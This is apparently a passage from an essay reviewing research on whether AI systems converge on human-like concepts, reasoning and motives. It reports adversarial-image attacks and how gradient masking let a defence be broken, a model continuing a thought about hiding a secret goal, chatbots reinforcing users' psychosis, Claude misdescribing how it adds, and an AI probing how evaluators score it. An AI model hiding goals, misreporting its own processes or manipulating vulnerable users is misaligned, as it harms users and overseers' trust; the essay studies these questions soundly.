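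Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by randomly shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set a cut-off, τ, that at most 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s is calibrated to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. In the five-item example, the cut-off would be 0.8, so the calibrated score would be zero.

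They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, a language model's ability correlated at 0.86 with its CKA score against the vision models. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. Similarly, two sketch maps can both show Belgium bordering France and Germany but put different distances between cities. They call their conclusion the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. According to EPFL, the researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis responded constructively.

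Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the surviving similarity extends to fine detail. In a collection of only 1,024 captioned pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so vision and language models will both find it. With millions to choose from, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

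When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in similar tests. The overlap between vision and language stayed steady only if the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always containing 1 per cent of the items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" neighbourhoods that remained after EPFL's calibration are actually broad categories.

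Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words to test whether agreement was low because the captions left out details such as a car's pose. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision networks. The vision networks agreed with one another about fine distinctions, and so did the language models, but the two groups organised them differently. The trend towards greater similarity over time also looks weaker than it did. Recent language models score higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they are no more similar to vision networks than the best earlier models were.

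This fits Kulveit's conditional view better than the view that all minds form the same representation. He expected learners with different senses to form partly different concepts, and these learners share the broad category "car" but arrange the cars within it differently. These finer distinctions may matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether an AI means what people mean by a word.

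### Numbers

Models can also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to how people think. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Each number has its own list of values, called an embedding, and the researchers used the Fourier transform to look for patterns that repeat as one counts upward. They found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every system trained on ordinary text, including transformers, language models with other architectures, and much older methods that learn only word embeddings.

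The same pattern appears in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People probably write 50 and 100 more often than 53 and 97. A system that recorded only these frequencies would also show the pattern, so it is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the pattern was usable. They trained a linear probe to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. For an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time, it scored no better than chance on the same data, although the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger. They prove that a network can have the pattern without a linear probe being able to recover the digit. The embeddings of numbers ending in 7 may differ on average from those of numbers ending in 6, which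 is enough to produce the pattern, but if each group is widely scattered, the groups overlap and the probe can't tell them apart.

To find the source of the usable structure, the researchers altered the training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the repeating pattern remained but the probe did no better than chance. When they swapped the numbers in one passage with those in another, the transformer's score dropped from 85 to 29. The model had evidently been learning from the words and numbers that appear together. The architecture also mattered, since LSTMs could learn the structure after the researchers added shortcut connections between layers.

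They also trained transformers only on addition. The models converged on the same structure when the sums had up to nine digits, but different training runs gave different results when the sums stayed below 1,000. The *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into pieces before a model processes it, caused this difference. It split long numbers into three-digit chunks, so the model had to add each pair of chunks and drop any thousands, carrying 1 where necessary. This is arithmetic on remainders, which favours repeating patterns. Short sums needed only one chunk per number, so nothing forced the models toward the same solution. In base 15, models trained on addition learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

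Fu and colleagues don't compare the models with people, but their result shows why agreement among models is weak evidence of agreement with us. The models agree partly because they share a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits, and no child learns arithmetic under that constraint. The human part of the result, the special role of ten, comes from our way of writing numbers. An AI trained on the records of a civilisation that counted in fifteens would presumably not give ten that role, and in this respect its mind would differ from ours.

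### Visual cortex and language areas

Comparing networks with brains tests the resemblance more directly, and the early results were encouraging. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, even though their training used no brain data. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict these responses better. Huh and colleagues cite this work in support of their hypothesis, arguing that brains and machines both have to extract the structure of the same world.

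*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a testable prediction from the hypothesis. If size, ability and training push models toward an ideal representation of reality, and brains share that representation, then each of these factors should also make models more like brains.

Earlier vision networks passed this test, but later ones did not. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), by Drew Linsley and colleagues, found that as networks became more accurate at classifying photographs, they became worse at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. The networks had come to rely on different image features from those the neurons responded to. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues more broadly that as networks have improved, their match to primate vision has levelled off and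 in some cases declined.

The networks in such comparisons often differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused the change. To address this, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks, varying the architecture, the size and the amount of data. They found that the average match to the brain levelled off rather than declined. It followed S = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16), where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, so it can never exceed 0.48. The match to behaviour, meaning how closely a network's mistakes resembled those of primates, followed S = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06), which keeps rising toward 1.

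| Training computation (operations) | Match to brain recordings | Match to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

These values come from the fitted curves, which Gokce and Schrimpf warn may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. The gap between the columns matters for the convergence argument because a network can increasingly confuse the same objects that primates confuse without its internal activity becoming much more like a primate's. Anyone who judged these networks only by their mistakes would think they were still becoming more brain-like.

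The plateau persisted when the networks learned without labels, so it isn't just an effect of training them on human categories. It might still be an effect of the training data, since the networks learned from still photographs, while a monkey moves around and handles things. The content of the pictures did matter. Training on handwritten digits barely improved the match to the brain, while training on a wide range of everyday objects improved it a lot.

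Some of the match was there before training. Convolutional networks already scored quite high with random weights. Image transformers started lower and needed more data to catch up, though all the architectures ended at similar levels. The convolutional networks' early lead gives a little support to the design version of the only-model argument, because engineers took their basic plan from research on the visual cortex. The transformers' later gains are better evidence of convergence, but only up to the level where the scores plateaued.

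For language, the match between models and brains kept improving for longer. Richard Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models, up to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights), better predicted brain scans of people listening to stories. More recent work suggests a limit here too. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models at many stages of training with recordings from the brain's language areas. The match followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. Once models predicted the next word better than people, further improvement no longer came with a closer match.

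People do much of their reasoning outside the brain's language areas, so a model's reasoning could still resemble activity elsewhere in the brain. That makes the finding less damaging to the convergence argument, but the study gives no evidence of such a resemblance. It also confirms that a model's ability doesn't reliably indicate how brain-like it is.

### Adversarial images

All these comparisons use ordinary pictures and sentences. Two concepts could match on every photograph ever taken and still differ on pictures no camera would produce. Researchers can search for such differences with *adversarial images*.

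An attacker uses the same kind of calculation as gradient descent, but changes the picture to increase the error and leaves the network's weights alone. If gᵢ is the rate at which the error rises as the i-th pixel value rises, the attacker raises that value by a tiny amount ε when gᵢ is positive and lowers it by ε when gᵢ is negative. Together, these changes raise the error by roughly ε·Σ|gᵢ|. A typical network's input has about 150,000 pixel values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large increase in the error. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda this way. It still looked like a panda to people, but the network was 99 per cent confident that it was a gibbon.

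The test is somewhat unfair, because nobody can calculate the gradients of a human brain and attack it in the same way. People might be fooled by equally odd pictures if anyone could find them. But the panda photograph still shows a difference between us and the network, since we weren't fooled by the change that fooled it.

Networks seem to converge on the features that make these attacks work, since an image designed to fool one network will often fool another. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and gave each picture the network's wrong label. They then trained a new network on only these pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network could recognise cats in unaltered photographs much better than chance. The faint patterns that people can't see must therefore be real regularities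 in photographs, which networks find and use.

Training networks on adversarial images can make them harder to fool. Gokce and Schrimpf found that it also improved the match to the brain, but only along the curve they had already fitted, so it did not get the networks past the plateau.

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried a different defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their classifier processes several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and combines predictions from several of its layers. An attack then has to work at every scale at once. The classifier resisted standard attacks well, and the attacks that succeeded changed the pictures in ways people could understand. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and making the white of the cloud into snow.

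Kulveit infers from this result that systems trained on internet pictures converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their architecture makes them treat an object the same way at different scales. If he is right, ordinary image networks have shallow versions of our concepts, and a fairly simple design change would give them deeper ones.

Later in 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr showed that the defence fails against better attacks. The standard attacks had missed changes that would fool the classifier because they followed its gradients, which the random noise and the way the classifier combines its predictions had made a poor guide. This problem is known as *gradient masking*. Using established methods for getting around it, the researchers cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from 62 per cent to 4 per cent on one standard set of images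 and from 48 per cent to 1 per cent on another. They changed no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3 per cent.

The cloud therefore turned into a mountain only because the attack was weak. Small changes could still fool the classifier, so it had not acquired a concept of "mountain" as robust as ours. Its gradients may well look more human than those of ordinary networks, but that falls far short of supporting Kulveit's claim that the right architecture makes human-like visual concepts convergent. It does strengthen his more general warning that concepts can match on ordinary cases and differ under pressure, because his own example of a deep match failed under a stronger attack.

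## Whether learning from human text produces a human-like mind

Writing records more about human thinking than photographs do, including how people argued, planned and changed their minds. So if learning from human data can make an AI system think like a person, a language model is the most likely example. But a network might predict text by doing roughly what the writers did, or by doing something quite different that produces the same words.

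### The case that predicting text reproduces thought

During pretraining, a network gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. On average, this loss equals

H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where P is the real distribution of ways that writers continue a passage and Q is the network's prediction. H(P) measures how unpredictable the writers are, which training can't change. D(P‖Q) measures the mismatch between Q and P, and training reduces it. A well-trained network therefore continues a passage much as its writer might have, and the writer's continuation depended on thought. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

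*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives examples of what good prediction seems to require. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs some grasp of long multiplication. In another example, a base model continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. It could hardly have written this without keeping track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

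The network might keep track of these things in a way that no person does. The best reason to expect otherwise is that a network has a limited number of weights and many writers to predict, so training should often favour reproducing the process behind the text. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, and so writes that 52 − 38 is 26. There are about 4,000 ways to subtract one two-digit number from a larger one. A network could memorise the child's answer to each, but running the child's faulty procedure takes only a few steps and predicts them all.

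The case is stronger when a language model reasons in writing. Each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the model has learned useful steps from people's writing, those steps can lead it to the right answer for the same reason they led people there.

### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion that such a network would think like the people it predicts. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post about the language models behind ChatGPT, he points out that an imitator only has to write something a person might have written, while a predictor has to find the words a particular person actually wrote.

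Predicting text can require very different work from writing or imitating it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer or an imitator could produce a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a predictor that has read only "8633" must find its factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but predicting the last word of somebody else's string would take extraordinary knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is different from being human, and harder, so he would be surprised if these models ended up thinking as humans do.

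In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she won't become drunk. If she did, she would start confusing the drunks with one another and her predictions would get worse, so training that rewarded accurate predictions would push her back toward sobriety. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a language model can't predict people the way we do, by imagining ourselves in their place, because it starts with random weights and has no human brain to use as a template.

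This is a good argument that a network need not resemble any one of its writers, but a less convincing one that it will lack their ways of thinking. The actress still needs to work out what a drunk would say, and the most efficient way to predict the child's subtraction may be to run the child's own procedure. The network would then contain a human procedure without being bad at subtraction. A network starts with no human template, but the people it learns to predict all have similar brains. Training might well produce one general model of a person, with adjustments for individuals, because that would take less capacity than millions of separate models.

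Critics of Yudkowsky's post also object to inferring from the difficulty of the prediction task that the resulting mind would be alien. A perfect predictor would have to factor enormous numbers, but we can infer little from this about a real network, which can't do it and gains almost nothing by trying. People also face a prediction task with no upper limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares a language model's prediction of the next piece of text with the brain's prediction of its next sensory input. If prediction as such made a mind alien, ours would be alien too. Language models and brains differ in what they predict and in the machinery that does the predicting. Yudkowsky mentions the machinery too, noting that a model had to predict in a fixed number of steps what a writer may have spent days on, although models that reason in writing can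 now take many more steps before they answer.

D(P‖Q) depends only on the network's predictions and not on its method, so the formula for the loss doesn't determine whether training produces a human-like mind. Which method the network learns will depend on what is easier for it to learn.

### Animals and ghosts

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, describes work on language models as "summoning ghosts". By ghosts he means imperfect replicas distilled from humanity's documents. He thinks the models are unlike animals but not wholly alien.

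Karpathy calls pretraining on internet text "our crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn this so quickly by moving its muscles at random and seeing what worked, so he argues that evolution must have built most of the skill into its brain. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining to give a model's billions of weights a useful starting point.

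The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned this comparison when he interviewed Karpathy in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The human genome is far too small to specify every synapse, so evolution seems to supply a procedure for learning rather than knowledge, while pretraining supplies a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy replied that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and develops general circuits for solving problems and adapting to the text in front of it. He suspects the facts hold the models back, and would like to remove much of that knowledge while keeping the problem-solving circuits.

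Karpathy draws the contrast more fully in *The space of minds*. An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world and deal with rivals and allies. A language model is shaped mostly by predicting text, and then by rewards for completing tasks and tests of which version users prefer. Evolution pushes animals toward general competence because an animal that fails at one vital task may die, whereas a language model that fails at one task just gets a slightly lower score, so its abilities can be very uneven. Karpathy's example is failing to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", a mistake earlier models were notorious for.

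These are good reasons to expect differences, but they concern how the two kinds of mind came about, and a defender of convergence could reply that different histories sometimes produce similar results. Karpathy himself notices similarities that nobody planned. He compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the text in front of it to a person's working memory. Patel quantified the difference between the two. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters learned from 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per token. It keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token it is currently reading, roughly 35 million times as much. People also remember the page in front of them far better than one they read last year, though probably not for the same reason.

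Karpathy thinks further training might make ghosts more like animals, or that ghosts might stay as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds.

### Choosing among characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, offer a more specific account of what the network learns. According to their *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly talk to. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to several earlier writers.

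The account explains some odd experimental results in which models behaved as if they had learned something about a character. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to give the number of US states as 38. Somebody who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, when there were 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking.

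Assistants also sometimes talk as if they had bodies. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic acknowledges in *The persona selection model*, a summary of the research, that it trains Claude to be warm and conversational, but it surely didn't train Claude to say it was wearing a blazer. The model seems to have filled in the character from the people in its training text.

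Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Researchers have found patterns of activity, called features, that are strong when a person in a text is being sarcastic or secretive. When they add one of these patterns to the network's activity, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive too. The network apparently uses the same representations for the Assistant as for people in stories, as one would expect if it has a general model of a person.

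But not all the characters resemble people. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model was probably drawing on that writing. Human text describes imagined machines as well as people, and a model can learn to play either.

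This account and the actress analogy both distinguish the performer from the part, but they differ on what the performer is. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is something unknown and not very human. Marks and colleagues compare this with an "operating system" view, on which the network only runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. They don't know which view is closer to the truth, or how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The character might explain less as developers rely more on rewards for correct answers, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero drifted away from ordinary human writing when trained with such rewards.

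### Human-like mistakes

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers, yet it sounds fine. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10 per cent of invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call such influences *content effects*.

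Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested language models for content effects in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They wrote new problems of three kinds, so that the models couldn't recall the answers, and gave them to both models and people. Both did better when the content supported the logically correct answer. The models were also less confident on problems that took people longer to answer.

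One of the tasks was Wason's card problem, in which a person decides which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". People are very bad at this with letters and numbers, and much better with familiar rules such as a minimum age for drinking. The models also did better with realistic rules. But large models did much better than people overall, and people's errors followed a different pattern. The models therefore resembled people only partly, even on tasks that psychologists designed to bring out human weaknesses.

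The effect may also have a different cause. Believable sentences are usually more probable as text than unbelievable ones, so a system that favours probable text would show a content effect whether or not it reasoned as we do. Tom McCoy and colleagues found strong signs of this tendency in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when the answer was improbable. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, and a careful person working letter by letter would find both about equally easy.

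The effect was smaller in o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. When McCoy and colleagues tested it in 2024, its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, and it wrote more reasoning for the improbable ones. These scores are out of date, since a current model that can write and run a program can easily decode the cipher. But they show that, at least in that model, training on reasoning reduced the influence of text prediction without removing it. People also rely on expectation, for example when they miss a typing error. To tell whether the models' content effects are human-like in origin, researchers would need to separate how believable a conclusion is from how probable its wording is.

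### Predicting human choices

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to model human behaviour with a language model. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who presented it in *Nature* in July 2025, started with Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it further on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

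They then tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the original Llama. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the participant's actual choice, so p was typically about 64 per cent for Centaur, 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also predicted choices in altered versions of the experiments, such as one with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships.

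Llama's score may be the more important one, because Llama predicted people's choices nearly as well as models psychologists designed for the purpose, even though its training had no special emphasis on psychology experiments. Ordinary text evidently contains a lot of information about how people decide.

Critics doubt that Centaur reaches these choices as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or changed the instructions for some tasks, Centaur still tended to predict what participants had chosen under the original ones, apparently because it had learned patterns in the answers that didn't depend on understanding the task. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make whole series of choices itself, instead of predicting each choice after seeing the participant's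 earlier ones, its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

Binz and colleagues' result concerns prediction, and they never claimed that Centaur has a human memory span. The critics' tests show that a system can predict people well while behaving quite differently when it acts alone, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of an actress.

### How Claude adds

Researchers can partly trace how a language model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that its last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Later features combined the two results to get 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

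When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This explanation didn't match the computation they had traced. The tracing has limits, because the researchers study a simplified replacement for the network and say they get satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they also checked parts of their findings by changing features inside the network and observing the effect.

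Claude could learn the explanation from the many texts that teach addition, while the different method it uses to compute sums developed because it gave correct answers. Texts about arithmetic rarely describe what happens in an adult's head during a quick sum, so Claude had little description of the human process to copy. This weakens the inference from the multiplication example. A network that continues a worked solution line by line has to follow the taught method because the steps are in the text, but a network that gives the answer at once may use a method of its own.

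People also give plausible accounts of mental processes they can't observe, so Claude's false explanation of how it adds isn't in itself a sign of an alien mind. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. Claude's method of addition is less human-like because it runs two calculations side by side, though even this is a matter of degree, since people sometimes estimate a sum and then fix the last digit.

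### A structure resembling a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without our awareness. We become conscious of something when a widely connected network makes it available to the rest of the brain, which lets us report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a similar structure in a band of Claude's middle layers. They used a method they call the Jacobian lens to look for representations that the model can put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input or internal value changes slightly. In *A global workspace in language models*, its account of the work, Anthropic compares the finding to the small part of our brain activity that we can describe, control and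 use for deliberate reasoning, rather than the automatic processing that keeps us upright.

That part of the resemblance is partly built into the method, which searches for representations the model can express. The more interesting claim is that the same representations have a special role in deliberate reasoning and flexible control. If that is true, Claude has something like the human division between automatic processing and reportable thought, although nobody designed it into the network.

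Convergence could explain this, since any system that needs to combine the results of many specialised processes may benefit from a shared channel. But copying could explain it too, because people write mostly about what was in their own workspace. They describe the plan they were considering and leave out how their eyes found the edge of a cup. A network that learns from such text might develop a workspace to keep track of the writers' reportable thoughts.

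The brain scientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory with the molecular neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, have also examined the finding. Anthropic invited them and other experts to comment in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the research was under way, and that the report changed partly in response. Their questions probably improved it. But the theory also inspired much of the research, which leaves a milder version of the worry about grid cells, that people who know what a brain contains are more likely to find it in a network.

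The two structures also differ. In the brain, loops of neurons keep information active by repeatedly exciting one another. A transformer passes activity through its layers in one direction for each token, although what it writes becomes part of its next input. Having a workspace in this functional sense doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the result doesn't demonstrate either answer.

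### The mimicry argument

Most of the evidence that language models resemble people comes from their writing, and developers built them to write like people. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober explain why this matters in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026).

They start with mimicry in nature. The monarch butterfly's wing pattern indicates that it is toxic. The viceroy butterfly has a similar pattern because predators avoid anything that looks like a monarch. A naturalist who knows this can't infer from the viceroy's wings that it is toxic. In general, a model has an observable feature that indicates some further feature. A mimic has a similar observable feature because of how a third party, the receiver, responds to the resemblance. The mimic may or may not have the further feature, but its appearance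 isn't a good reason to think it does.

A toy that says "hello" is a simple mimic. When a person says the word, it usually indicates an intention to greet someone, whereas the toy is designed to say it because children will hear it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are much more complicated mimics. Pretraining strengthens patterns that match human text and suppresses those that don't, so different texts would have led the model to give different answers, even if the world had been the same. We therefore can't infer consciousness from a model's conversation as we could from a person's.

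The argument doesn't establish that language models lack consciousness. The easiest way to look like a monarch butterfly might have been to produce the same poison, and a mimic might need to acquire the real feature to fool a demanding enough receiver. For example, the obvious way for a system to act over a long period as if it has a memory is to have one. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that models become less like pure mimics as developers reward them for correct answers and successful actions, but still attribute most of the resemblance to pretraining.

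Although their subject is consciousness, part of their argument also applies to reasoning. They apply it to knowledge, denying that a model shows it knows Sacramento is the capital of California just by saying so. But reasoning is easier to test than consciousness, because someone can give the system a new problem and check its answer. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on what its author is like, so a system that reliably proves new theorems is doing more than appearing clever.

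However, success doesn't show that a system reasons as people do, and the mimicry argument applies almost fully here. A model may write "let me reconsider", describe carrying the 1 or accept a believable fallacy, but training on human text would produce these resemblances even if the underlying process were quite different. The same resemblances would be much stronger evidence of human-like reasoning in an alien that had never met us, or in a system like AlphaZero that learned without human examples.

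This objection applies less to evidence from inside a network, because developers train a model's outputs to look human but don't usually train its middle layers to look like a brain. The features the network uses for both people and the Assistant, and the apparent workspace, are therefore better evidence about whether a model's mind is human-like than human-sounding conversation is. For the same reason, the strange method Claude used for addition is better evidence than the ordinary explanation it gave.

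## Whether motives converge as concepts do

A network that predicts stories well needs equally accurate concepts of kindness and cruelty, because kind and cruel characters do different things. Learning to predict text can therefore give a network both concepts without giving it a reason to pursue either.

A dietitian and a sweet manufacturer may both know which foods children crave, but the dietitian uses this knowledge to plan healthy meals that children will eat, while the manufacturer uses it to sell more sweets. Let c(x) measure how kind an action x is, and suppose that an agent chooses its actions partly by w·c(x), where w is the weight it gives to kindness. Reading about people helps a learner to get c right, but w could be positive, negative or zero for the same c. Evidence that AI systems share our concepts is therefore evidence about c, while their motives depend on w.

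In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training has some effect on w, since it makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but they say this doesn't help much. They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with someone correcting their typos than the whole of Shakespeare, but still won't manage it. This comparison assumes that training is nearly as undirected as a monkey's typing, which people who expect human-like AI would deny. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument in their example of chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic, even though those chatbots have surely learned what kindness is.

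### Curiosity and the value of information

Curiosity is one of the likelier human motives to appear in an AI, because any capable system has to find things out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that even curiosity probably won't appear. A curious person wants an answer, enjoys getting it, and often thinks that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. They argue that only finding the answer is useful for other goals, and that a different kind of mind could do that by calculating the *value of information*.

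Let U(a, s) be the payoff from action a when the world is in state s, which the agent doesn't yet know. The value of learning s is

E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)],

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the agent can expect if it learns s before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it has to choose first.

Suppose a safe option pays 50 and a risky one pays either 100 or 0, at even odds. Both options are worth 50 on average. An agent that knew the outcome in advance would take the risky option when it was going to pay 100 and the safe one otherwise, so it could expect ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75. The information is therefore worth 75 − 50 = 25, so the agent should pay 10 for it but not 30. If the safe option paid 100, the information would be worth nothing, because the agent would take the safe option whatever it learned. A curious person might still want to know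 how the gamble would have turned out.

The formula seems to miss cases in which curiosity is unexpectedly useful, as when someone digs up an odd patch of soil and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that our instincts about what to investigate come from what tended to be useful to our ancestors. We are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured ground, and not at all curious about a hand still attached to its wrist. An AI could notice such patterns too, and adopt a policy of always investigating squawks but checking the ground only when that takes little effort. It might even do better than we do, since human curiosity evolved long before science and many students find Thor's anger more interesting than the mathematics of lightning.

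They also argue that an AI without curiosity would have no reason to add it. People open car doors to get into cars. A drug that made opening them delightful wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and might leave some people opening and closing the door all day. Similarly, an AI could explore thoroughly to serve its goals without enjoying novelty or getting bored. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might use up a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then turn every other galaxy it could reach into the best cheesecake it had found.

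This is convincing about an AI that can already calculate well, but a limited mind can't do the full calculation. It would have to consider every answer it might get and the best action after each one, and thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. A drive to investigate surprising things is a substitute that takes much less computation. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues gave a game-playing system extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. It beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which ordinary rewards are very rare.

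Artificial curiosity can also go wrong in ways that ours doesn't. In related experiments, Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent in a maze for seeing things it couldn't predict. A television that showed random pictures greatly slowed the agent's progress, whereas a person would soon have lost interest in the pictures.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded for exploring might develop instincts and desires about information, and that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. But they doubt that such drives would look exactly like human curiosity, and they think a superintelligent AI might replace them with something more efficient. It could be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an AI was seeking information because of a learned drive or because it had calculated that the information would be useful. An AI that went to great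 lengths to find out how its evaluators were scoring it, for example, might be doing so for either reason.

### Instrumental convergence

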